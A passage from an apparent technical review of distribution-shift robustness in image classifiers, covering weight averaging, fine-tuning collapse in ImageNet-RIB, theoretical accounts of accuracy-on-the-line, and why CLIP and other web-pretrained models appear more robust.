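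The gain for the JFT network is smaller. Equal averaging lowers its ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points, so Wortsman and colleagues give more weight to the fine-tuned version. With α = 0.8, ImageNet accuracy is 85.2%, almost unchanged, and average accuracy on the shifted sets is 72.0%, a gain of 2.2 points. The gain is 4.0 points on ImageNet-A, 3.2 on ImageNet-R, 2.1 on ObjectNet, 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and zero on ImageNetV2. The value of 0.8 looks good partly because they had the shifted results when they chose it. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone would give a value of 0.9 or higher and a gain of at most 1.4 points.

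Averaging also helped when the network was poor at the task before fine-tuning. On iWildCam's unseen cameras, a CLIP network's macro F1 (where 100 is perfect) was 15.5 before fine-tuning and 39.9 after, and the equal average of the two networks scored 46.1. On the satellite images, averaging raised accuracy in the worst region from 46.0% to 49.5%.

Fine-tuning settings can matter as much as the averaging. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network for ten epochs with two learning rates, one ten times the other. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy on the shifted sets differed by up to 8 points. A researcher who tunes the settings on ImageNet alone would not notice the loss. Fine-tuning settings may be one reason the Instagram networks kept more of their gain than other pretrained networks in the 2020 testbed, since Facebook fine-tuned them with a learning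 rate 400 times lower than for training from scratch. The testbed cannot confirm this because it has no Instagram network that was fine-tuned differently.

Averaging the weights in this way requires a network that can already do the task before fine-tuning. Image-text models can, and so can JFT networks if their classes are mapped to those of the task, but many pretrained networks have no suitable output layer. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) solves this by averaging a linear probe with a network fine-tuned from that probe.

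### When more pretraining data leaves a network worse off

In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) study networks that are fine-tuned further on a small, specialised dataset. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C, and two sets of ImageNet photographs that a program converted into cartoons and drawings. They fine-tune a network on one variant, measure how much its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeat this for all eight. The score is the average change, which is a form of relative robustness (τ).

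The networks in the main experiment had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows accuracies for one architecture, ViT-B/16, after ordinary fine-tuning. Each accuracy is an average over the eight variants, calculated from the published figures.

| Pretraining data | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, strong augmentation | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
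| ImageNet-21k, strong augmentation | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned images | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion captioned images | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The two networks that started out most accurate ended up about half as accurate as the network trained only on ImageNet. Hwang and colleagues also compared smaller CLIP networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and found that the loss grew with the size of the pretraining set, from 7.3 points for 100 million LAION images to 23.8 for 400 million and 33.0 for 2 billion. SigLIP 2, an image-text model from 2025, lost 25.7 points.

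Fine-tuning on ImageNet's own 50,000 validation photographs lowered the LAION-2B network's accuracy by 16.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 32.5 on ImageNet-R, so the unusual styles of some variants are not the cause of the loss. The same fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-21k network with strong augmentation by only about 3 points on each. The size of the fine-tuning set matters more, as a LAION-2B network lost much less accuracy when it had more ImageNet images per class.

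The size of the collapse depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP models with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate around 0.00001. With those settings, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still learned the new data almost perfectly. CLIP networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet lost between 0.9 and 2.6 points.

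Hwang and colleagues stress that, even then, the networks pretrained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's data lost the most. But they also started higher, so after losing 4.8 points the LAION-2B network was still at about 57%, roughly level with the ImageNet-21k network with strong augmentation and well ahead of the one trained only on ImageNet. Larger pretraining sets therefore lead to worse results only under harsh fine-tuning, although they may lead to larger losses even when fine-tuning is not harsh.

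Under the harsh settings, training a linear probe first hardly helped, and the LAION-2B network still lost 37.1 points. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning equally reduced the drop to 21.6 points. Giving the earlier weights 90% of the total reduced it to 2.4, but Hwang and colleagues found that proportion by searching on the test results, and the resulting network learns less of the new task. Training only the last layer lost 2.0 points, with a similar drop in performance on the new data.

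No network in this benchmark was pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram images. The closest are the ImageNet-21k networks, which also learned from category labels, and none of them collapsed. Their pretraining set is far smaller than JFT-300M, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of label-based training from the effect of dataset size.

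## Why can outside data lift a model above the line at all?

To explain why some networks rise above the baseline line, one first has to explain why hundreds of networks with different designs fall almost exactly on it. Classical theoretical bounds are little help, because they only limit how far a model's accuracy can differ between two datasets, which leaves room for a wide scatter.

### The Gaussian model

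Miller and colleagues derive a line from a simple task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class +1 follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred at μ, and inputs of class −1 follow one centred at −μ, with noise σ in every direction. In the shifted data, the centre and the noise both change:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α scales the original signal, γ scales the noise, and the centre moves a distance β along Δ, a random unit vector.

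A linear classifier has a list of weights θ. It answers +1 when θ·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Its accuracy follows in four steps:

1. The answer is right when y(θ·x) is positive.
2. On the original data, y(θ·x) follows a bell curve with mean μ·θ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ.
3. The original accuracy is therefore Φ(μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
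4. Putting in the shifted centre and noise gives the shifted accuracy, Φ((α μ·θ + β Δ·θ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

The probit function is the inverse of Φ. Applying it to both accuracies gives

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (Δ·θ/‖θ‖)

Without the last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. The last term depends on Δ·θ/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between Δ and θ. A classifier trained only on the original data can't depend on Δ, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of 1/√d. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's distance from the line on the probit scale is at most (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

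They simulated the model with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.032. With these values the last term is typically about 0.05, or 1.6 percentage points at an accuracy near 75%. Linear classifiers followed the predicted line, as did nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The model also explains the finding that training on more ImageNet images does not change effective robustness (ρ). Extra images from the original source help a classifier find μ but contain no information about Δ.

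### How outside data breaks the assumption

Images from another source may contain information about Δ, so a classifier θ trained on them can align with Δ. For example, a classifier with an original accuracy of 84.1% is at 1.0 on the probit scale. With a slope of 0.7, the line predicts a probit accuracy of 0.7 on the shifted data, or 75.8%. If the Δ term adds 0.1, the shifted accuracy is Φ(0.8) = 78.8%, and ρ is +3.0 points. In the simulated setting, this requires a cosine of only 0.0063 between θ and Δ, or an angle of 89.6° instead of 90°.

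Outside data can also push a network below the line, because the Δ term can be negative. A term of −0.1 would lower the shifted accuracy to 72.6%. The term has less effect when accuracy is near 100%. At an original accuracy of 97.7%, adding 0.1 raises the shifted accuracy by only 1.4 points.

Miller and colleagues simulated outside data by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution. Its centre was the shifted distribution's centre plus a further random displacement, and its noise was √2 times larger. Accuracy rose on the shifted distribution and fell on the original one. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes shows the same trade-off, with a high ρ but lower ImageNet accuracy than its ordinary counterpart. The Instagram networks gained accuracy on both test sets, probably because they also learned a lot about ImageNet's own classes from their training images.

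In the simulation, classifiers trained with the same amount of outside data fell roughly on one line, and the line differed for each amount. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a similar separation among 75 real models, with image-only and image-text models each following their own accuracy line.

### What the Gaussian model leaves out

With two classes, the model's line always passes through 50% on both datasets. The ImageNetV2 fit instead predicts 38% for a standard network with 50% accuracy on ImageNet. More seriously, nobody can measure Δ for a real test set, so the model can't predict which outside collection will help or, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, which real shifts will produce a line.

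It predicts that the line should break when a shift changes the shape of the noise. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, adding noise that was equal in all directions gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same covariance as the images gave an R² of 0.93.

The line also depends on Δ being random, and it fails if someone chooses Δ to hurt a particular classifier. In the simulated setting, a displacement aimed directly against a classifier would lower its shifted accuracy from 75.8% to about 59%, even at 3% of the random displacement's length. ImageNet-A resembles this case, because Hendrycks and colleagues picked photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

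The model also assumes correct labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features can make the slope negative, so models with higher original accuracy do worse on the shifted data.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Another explanation compares the networks' answers and doesn't assume bell curves. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, define the dominance probability of two models as the share of images that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If networks with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, this share would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Among 66 ImageNet networks, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, so the more accurate networks got right most of the images that the less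 accurate ones did.

If each network gets right every image that weaker networks do, the networks are nearly forced onto a line. Suppose three such networks get 600, 700 and 800 of 1,000 images right. The middle network gets 100 images right that the weakest misses, and the strongest gets another 100. On a new test set, the middle network stays on the line between the other two if both groups of 100 grow or shrink in the same proportion.

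The proportions can differ only by a limited amount if the two test sets are close. Mania and Sra checked 274,560 such groups, defined by which of three networks classify an image correctly. On ImageNetV2, each group's share of the images was between 0.69 and 1.38 times its share on ImageNet, with an extra allowance of less than a percentage point. In the worst case, the middle network's group grows to 138 images and the strongest network's shrinks to 69, which puts the middle network about 3.5 points off the line. The extra allowance raises this limit to 5.5 points.

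Both conditions are necessary for this guarantee. Mania and Sra construct an example in which the networks are perfectly ordered but the test sets are far apart, and the middle network is 20 points off the line. In another, the test sets are as close as ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but the networks err independently, and the deviation is 16 points.

Real networks are not perfectly ordered. Allowing dominance probabilities of up to 5% raises the limit for the three networks to 8.4 points, or 4.2 points from the best line through them. The 66 real networks all lie within about one point of their fitted curve. The guarantee is therefore too loose to explain why the line is so precise, and a ρ of +1.5 could occur even when both conditions hold.

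Mania and Sra infer that a network can gain effective robustness in two ways. It can correctly classify the kinds of images that are much more common in the new test set, so that the two sets no longer count as close, or it can differ from earlier networks in which images it gets right. They guess that CLIP differs in the second way but do not test this. They also do not explain why ordinary networks are so similar in this respect.

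### Images that only the robust networks get right

Andreassen and colleagues ran that test on the largest Big Transfer network pretrained on JFT-300M and on a CLIP network. The JFT network had higher dominance probabilities at the point in fine-tuning where its ρ peaked than the standard networks have with one another, and so did CLIP without fine-tuning. The closeness condition still held, with 99.8% of the groups inside the range that Mania and Sra had found. These networks were therefore robust because they classified different images correctly than the standard networks did.

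Andreassen and colleagues also looked at the 4.8% of ImageNet test images, about 2,400, that no standard network classified correctly. The JFT network at its peak got 237 of them right, about 10%, and CLIP got about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 classes, with at most three from any class. The researchers inspected all 237 and saw no pattern. They suggest that standard networks share one scale of difficulty and that pretraining on unfamiliar images gives a network a different one.

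Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get only two or three of these images right. But some probably have doubtful labels or show several objects, so a network could match the label by choosing differently between plausible answers, without being better at recognizing what the image shows. In any case, the 237 images are only 0.5% of the test set.

After fine-tuning, when the JFT network had lost most of its ρ, its dominance probabilities were close to those of standard networks, though it still disagreed with them slightly more than they did with one another. CLIP is a partial exception, because it had no effective robustness after its last layer was fitted to ImageNet, yet its average dominance probability was slightly higher than that of the fine-tuned JFT network, whose ρ was about one point. Differing from standard networks is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

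### What pretraining can and cannot repair

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that pretraining helps a network extrapolate to inputs outside the range of its fine-tuning data but does not correct for misleading patterns within that data.

Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss. Suppose one input feature measures darkness, and every training photograph was taken by day, so the feature is always zero. As in the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning changes the weights only along directions present in the training data, so the darkness weight keeps the value that pretraining gave it and affects the answers at night. In general, the final weights are

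ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs)

where w* depends only on the training data.

Now suppose the feature records whether a photograph was taken indoors, and 90% of the cats but only 10% of the dogs are indoors. The feature varies in training, so fine-tuning sets its weight to whatever fits the training data best, regardless of its starting value, and pretraining therefore can't remove the bias.

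Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea on vision transformers with four artificial shifts of ImageNet. They fine-tuned two existing pretrained models, CLIP and the image-only AugReg, each in several ways.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | ρ of pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | Random tint | Close to zero |
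| Class frequencies | Half the classes are four times as common as the rest | Frequencies reversed | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The result for misleading tints held for most strengths of the bias, but pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. The researchers suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that they were almost outside the training range. Gentle fine-tuning, with a low learning rate or few epochs, also left substantial ρ on this shift, but it reduced accuracy. This fits the rise and fall of ρ during fine-tuning, since the theorem describes only a classifier that has finished training.

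For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of another test set and used its output to split that test set into images inside and outside ImageNet's range. They counted an image as outside if it was less than a fifth as likely to occur in ImageNet as in the other set. They then measured ρ for 55 pretrained networks against 78 trained from scratch.

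| Test set | Images within ImageNet's range | Images outside it | Where pretraining gave substantial ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Neither part |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Outside only |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Outside only |

The images outside the range are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Reweighting them to match the difficulty of the other images reduced the gains, but the gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R remained large. The comparison is still weak for ImageNet-Sketch, because accuracy on 162 images has a margin of error of about seven points.

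ImageNetV2 fits the argument less well. The splitting method places four-fifths of its images outside the range, but no pretrained network had a ρ above 1.80 points, even with a billion parameters and two billion training images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that the images look much like ImageNet's and may just be harder to classify. If so, the splitting method is unreliable here, and its classifier may have detected an irrelevant difference, such as image compression.

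They advise pairing pretraining with a separate remedy for bias. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a network can learn to use gender to predict hair colour. A CLIP network fine-tuned on the whole collection had very little effective robustness. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 images of women, half of them copies with the hair colour edited. This network was accurate and robust, and it performed better on men than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data.

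Larger pretraining sets may not remove bias either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by auditing 194 image-text models on the group each one handles least accurately.

### Which shifts should benefit

Combining Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule with the requirement that outside data contain information about the shift gives a prediction for each test set. The predictions agree with the results, but those results were already known, so the agreement shows only that the explanation is consistent with them.

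| Test set | What is new | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings, paintings and other renditions | Large if the outside data include renditions | Up to +29.1 points on ImageNet-R with Instagram, about zero with YFCC-100M |
| ObjectNet | Unusual rotations, backgrounds and camera angles | Clear | Small in the 2020 testbed |
| iWildCam | Unfamiliar cameras | Clear | Clear, even from ImageNet |
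| Satellite images | Later years, but also uneven coverage of regions | Partial | None from ImageNet, some from CLIP |
| Tissue slides | Another hospital's staining | None, unless the outside data include similar slides | None from ImageNet |
| ImageNetV2 | Very little | Small | At most about two points |

ObjectNet fits the rule least well. Fewer than 50 of its images counted as within ImageNet's range, so the rule predicts a larger gain than the 2020 networks showed. The satellite result is also disputed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some effective robustness when they fine-tuned the whole CLIP network, but Miller and colleagues found almost none when they trained only its last layer.

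Extrapolation can also go wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment where a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in images. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 mostly ignored them.

### Why some datasets helped and others did not

The explanations work best for renditions, where we know how the test images differ from ImageNet and an outside collection either contains many renditions or does not. The CLIP experiment that removed renditions from the training data supports this directly. It is less clear why the ImageNet-21k models and the YFCC students gained nothing, because nobody has counted the renditions in their training images.

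None of the explanations accounts for why Instagram images helped on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet-21k mostly did not. Under the Gaussian model, one can always say that Instagram contained information about Δ, but this only restates the result unless Δ can be identified beforehand. The extrapolation rule correctly predicts small gains but does not rank the datasets. It also cannot explain why Noisy Student had effective robustness and the ResNet-101 pretrained on the same JFT-300M images did not.

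Model similarity is the easiest of these ideas to test further. Andreassen and colleagues measured dominance probabilities only for Big Transfer and CLIP, but the Instagram networks are public, and the calculation needs only their predictions on ImageNet's validation images. If the Instagram networks get different images right than standard networks do, and the fine-tuned ImageNet-21k networks do not, that would link the gain on ImageNetV2 to what the networks learned from the outside images. If the Instagram and ImageNet-21k networks look alike on this measure, the gain of one or two points more likely comes from the small differences between test sets that the similarity argument allows.

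## What did image-text models show about where the gain comes from?

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, had several times more effective robustness (ρ) on the natural test sets than the networks pretrained on JFT-300M or Instagram. It also differed from them in its training images, its use of captions, its training objective, and its ability to classify ImageNet's pictures without any training on ImageNet. Later experiments varied these one at a time, and most of them suggest that the gain comes more from the images and the lack of ImageNet training than from the captions.

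### CLIP on the same test sets

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million web images with their accompanying text. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Each training step uses 32,768 image-text pairs and a contrastive objective, which adjusts both networks so that each image's vector lies closer to the vector of its own text than to those of the other texts. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a lighthouse" for every class and picks the class whose phrase lies closest to the image.

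The table compares the best CLIP model with the strongest JFT and Instagram networks in the 2020 testbed. The ρ values come from the ImageNetV2 fit by Andreassen and colleagues.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student, JFT-300M | 88.3% | 80.2% | +0.4 | 84.9% | 74.7% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
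| ResNeXt-101 32x48d, Instagram, adjusted to test resolution | 86.4% | 78.0% | +0.9 | 68.4% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| CLIP, linear probe on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | +0.1 | 75.3% | 84.2% | 57.4% | 66.2% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | +5.9 | 77.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% |

Noisy Student's ρ is lower here than the testbed's +1.11 because Radford and colleagues list a slightly lower ImageNetV2 accuracy for it. Zero-shot CLIP's ρ is more than five times as large by either figure. A standard network with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would lose 12 points on ImageNetV2. CLIP loses 6, closing about half of the gap, while Noisy Student closed an eighth. Across all seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models close up to 75% of the gap. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places OpenAI's models far above the baseline on the average of five shifted sets.

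Despite its high ρ, CLIP is 8 to 10 points less accurate than the two older networks on ImageNetV2. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had positive relative robustness (τ) over standard models on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other tests, which were not natural shifts, they were generally no more robust than standard models.

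Guessing can inflate ρ, and it could account for part of CLIP's +5.9. Replacing about 11% of the linear probe's answers with guesses would lower its ImageNet accuracy to zero-shot CLIP's 76.2% and its ImageNetV2 accuracy to 67.7%, which is 2.4 points below zero-shot CLIP's 70.1%. The JFT vision transformer that Wortsman and colleagues tested before fine-tuning had no such lead, though its ρ was almost as high (+5.2). On the other four sets in the table, zero-shot CLIP leads the linear probe with guesses by 9 to 14 points, so most of its robustness to larger shifts is real.

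Part of CLIP's advantage comes from being able to choose the class names. An ImageNet classifier has to combine its own classes to cover the broad categories of the two video sets. For "person" in the YouTube frames, it can only combine baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, whereas CLIP can use the word "person". On those frames, CLIP gets 95.2% with names chosen for the set, against 67.7% for Noisy Student and 68.7% for CLIP's own linear probe. Choosing names for each test set added five points to CLIP's average effective robustness, nearly all of it on a few sets.

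The linear probe raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy improved much only on ImageNetV2, the shifted set most like ImageNet. Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1 to 128 images per class, and ρ shrank as the number of ImageNet images grew. With the last layer fully trained, CLIP's ρ on ImageNetV2 is no larger than that of the JFT and Instagram networks. Much of the apparent difference between CLIP and its predecessors therefore arises because CLIP was tested before training on ImageNet and the others were tested after.

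### Training with and without captions

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. To isolate the effect of captions, they needed images that had both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. The text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of these images.

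They trained one ResNet-50 on these images as a CLIP model, using only captions, and others as ordinary classifiers, using only labels. The CLIP model was much less accurate, so the fair comparison is with classifiers trained on fewer images.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
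| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

The captioned model beats both of its neighbours in the table on only one of the shifted sets, ObjectNet, by one to three points, and it trails both on ImageNet-Sketch. This is not what we would expect if captions produced robustness. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy to as much as 38.3% but did not raise ρ.

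Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does gain robustness, the 14.8 million captioned images of YFCC-15M:

1. They took a vision transformer pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and discarded the text.
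3. They fine-tuned the network on those images as an ordinary classifier, for a single pass.

The resulting model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. The first model's training was not image-only, because its labels still came from the text. The approach resembles Facebook's 2018 training on hashtags, and the result suggests that noisy web labels can substitute for full captions.

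The remaining candidates did not explain the gain either. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone gave little or no ρ. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, some wordings raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size by citing the earlier experiments with subsets of ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues' later mixtures of web sources better support ruling out size, because they consist of images from outside ImageNet.

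The models in these experiments also reached only 30% to 50% ImageNet accuracy, far below the best CLIP's 76%, and were trained on Flickr titles, which make poor captions. Santurkar and colleagues reached a different conclusion for transfer learning, arguing that image-text training gives more robust models than SimCLR when the dataset is large enough and the captions are descriptive and consistent.

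### A small dataset and a large meta-analysis

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes so they could compare captions and labels at high accuracy without hundreds of millions of images. They built JANuS, a collection of labeled and captioned images of those classes from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC. People checked the labels of more than 50,000 new images, and the labels for LAION and YFCC came from text matching.

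The table shows ResNet-50s trained with ordinary labels. Shifted accuracy is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A for the classes in the task.

| Training data | Images | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same, with OpenImages | 0.24 million | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
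| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-21k and ImageNet | about 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The JANuS network in the fifth row is 2.9 points less accurate than the ImageNet network on original images and almost 20 points more accurate on shifted ones, so movement along the baseline can't explain its lead. Training on five times as many images from ImageNet-21k gave a much smaller gain. But JANuS has an advantage in this comparison, because all of its images belong to the 100 tested classes. A ResNet-50 from the 2020 testbed whose training drew on 940 million Instagram images gets 74%, only about four points more than the network trained on 2.4 million.

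Feuer and colleagues call their JANuS network, trained on 2.4 million images, comparable to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. But most of CLIP's images have nothing to do with these 100 classes. Fang and colleagues could match 11% of the images in YFCC-15M to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If CLIP's data were similar and evenly spread across those classes, it would hold about 4.6 million images of the 100 classes, roughly twice as many as JANuS. This rough estimate suggests that the two networks were trained on similar amounts of relevant data. CLIP can also recognise many things that the JANuS network can't.

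When Feuer and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on JANuS with captions instead of labels, the captions never gave more robustness than labels, and above about half a million images they gave less. All of these numbers are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each network every 32 epochs and reported its best accuracy on the shifted test sets, which means they used the test data to choose which result to report.

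An earlier study by the same group, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about captions. It counts a model as robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Of more than 200 models, only the image-text models ALIGN, BASIC and CLIP met both criteria, keeping 98%, 97% and 94% of their accuracy. Noisy Student kept 81% and the adjusted Instagram network 79%. SEER, a network of about 10 billion parameters trained on a billion images without labels, kept 68%. The study concludes that four properties always occur together in robust models: image-text contrastive training, at least 400 million noisily labelled examples, a large network, and enough training to reach high accuracy.

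The study can't tell which of the four properties mattered, because only three models succeeded and all three had all four. It also compares image-text models tested zero-shot with networks trained on ImageNet. The published scores for Noisy Student and the Instagram network equal each model's average accuracy on the five shifted sets in the CLIP table divided by its ImageNet accuracy. By the same calculation, CLIP scores 97% zero-shot but only 84% with a linear probe. The linear-probe version has all four properties and still fails the test, so the lack of ImageNet training may also explain the zero-shot models' success.

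### Is ImageNet the right reference?

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues explain why measuring ρ against ImageNet accuracy alone favours models trained on other datasets. A model trained on LAION scores lower on ImageNet than its general ability suggests, so the baseline predicts low accuracy under distribution shift and the model appears robust.

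They therefore add a second reference set, made of held-out YFCC or LAION images that they labelled by finding ImageNet class names in the captions. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the second set, the predicted shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b),

where expit is the inverse of the logit and w₁, w₂ and b come from a fit. The baseline line becomes a plane. To fit it, Shi and colleagues used 103 models for the comparison with YFCC and 107 for LAION, including models trained on mixtures with ImageNet. Unlike the baseline of Taori and colleagues, both the line and the plane are fitted to all of these models together, not just to those trained on ImageNet.

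| Test set | LAION models in the fit: ρ from ImageNet alone | ρ from both sets | Public LAION models outside the fit: ρ from ImageNet alone | ρ from both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | +22.6 | +1.3 |

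The plane also predicts much better. On ImageNet-R, it explains 98% of the variance in the LAION comparison, up from 22%. For models trained on YFCC, the average ρ falls from +2.6 to +0.8.

You can largely tell which collection a model learned from by the gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and on LAION images. Controlling for both accuracies therefore comes close to controlling for the training data, so the gain should vanish if the training data cause it. The result fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that nothing about CLIP beyond its training images explains the gain. But zero-shot CLIP is still just as good at recognising drawings, so someone choosing between models for use on unfamiliar pictures can reasonably prefer the one with the higher ρ on the old measure.

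The JFT and Instagram networks in the 2020 testbed finished their training on ImageNet. CLIP models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet give a hint of how adding a second reference would change the results for these networks. The models pretrained on LAION had an average ρ of −1.3 with ImageNet as the only reference and +2.0 with both references. For those pretrained on YFCC, the averages were −1.0 and −0.3. The second reference raised ρ in both cases, so there is no particular reason to expect it to erase the Instagram networks' gain of one or two points on ImageNetV2. It is much more likely to reduce the ρ of about +5 for JFT networks tested without ImageNet training, since that ρ arises in the same way as CLIP's.

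Outsiders can't do the calculation for JFT or Instagram because the method requires images from the training distribution, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Google could hold out JFT images for the 941 labels that match ImageNet classes, and Facebook could do the same with its 1,500 hashtags. Each company would also have to train dozens of models on mixtures of its collection and ImageNet to fit the plane.

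### Image-only models catch up

If captions are not essential, a network trained on enough suitable images without text should match image-text models. In 2023 this was only partly true. *DINOv2* (2023) reported linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch that were 22 to 30 points higher than those of an earlier image-only model pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its model was more accurate than the best image-text model in the comparison on ImageNet-A, but less accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

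Siméoni and colleagues (2025) trained *DINOv3*, a successor to DINOv2 with 7 billion parameters. A student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for the same picture, with no labels or captions. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a medical ultrasound benchmark that uses DINOv3 as a strong general baseline, the training data were 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts. DINOv3 thus draws on the same site as Facebook's 2018 networks but doesn't use the hashtags.

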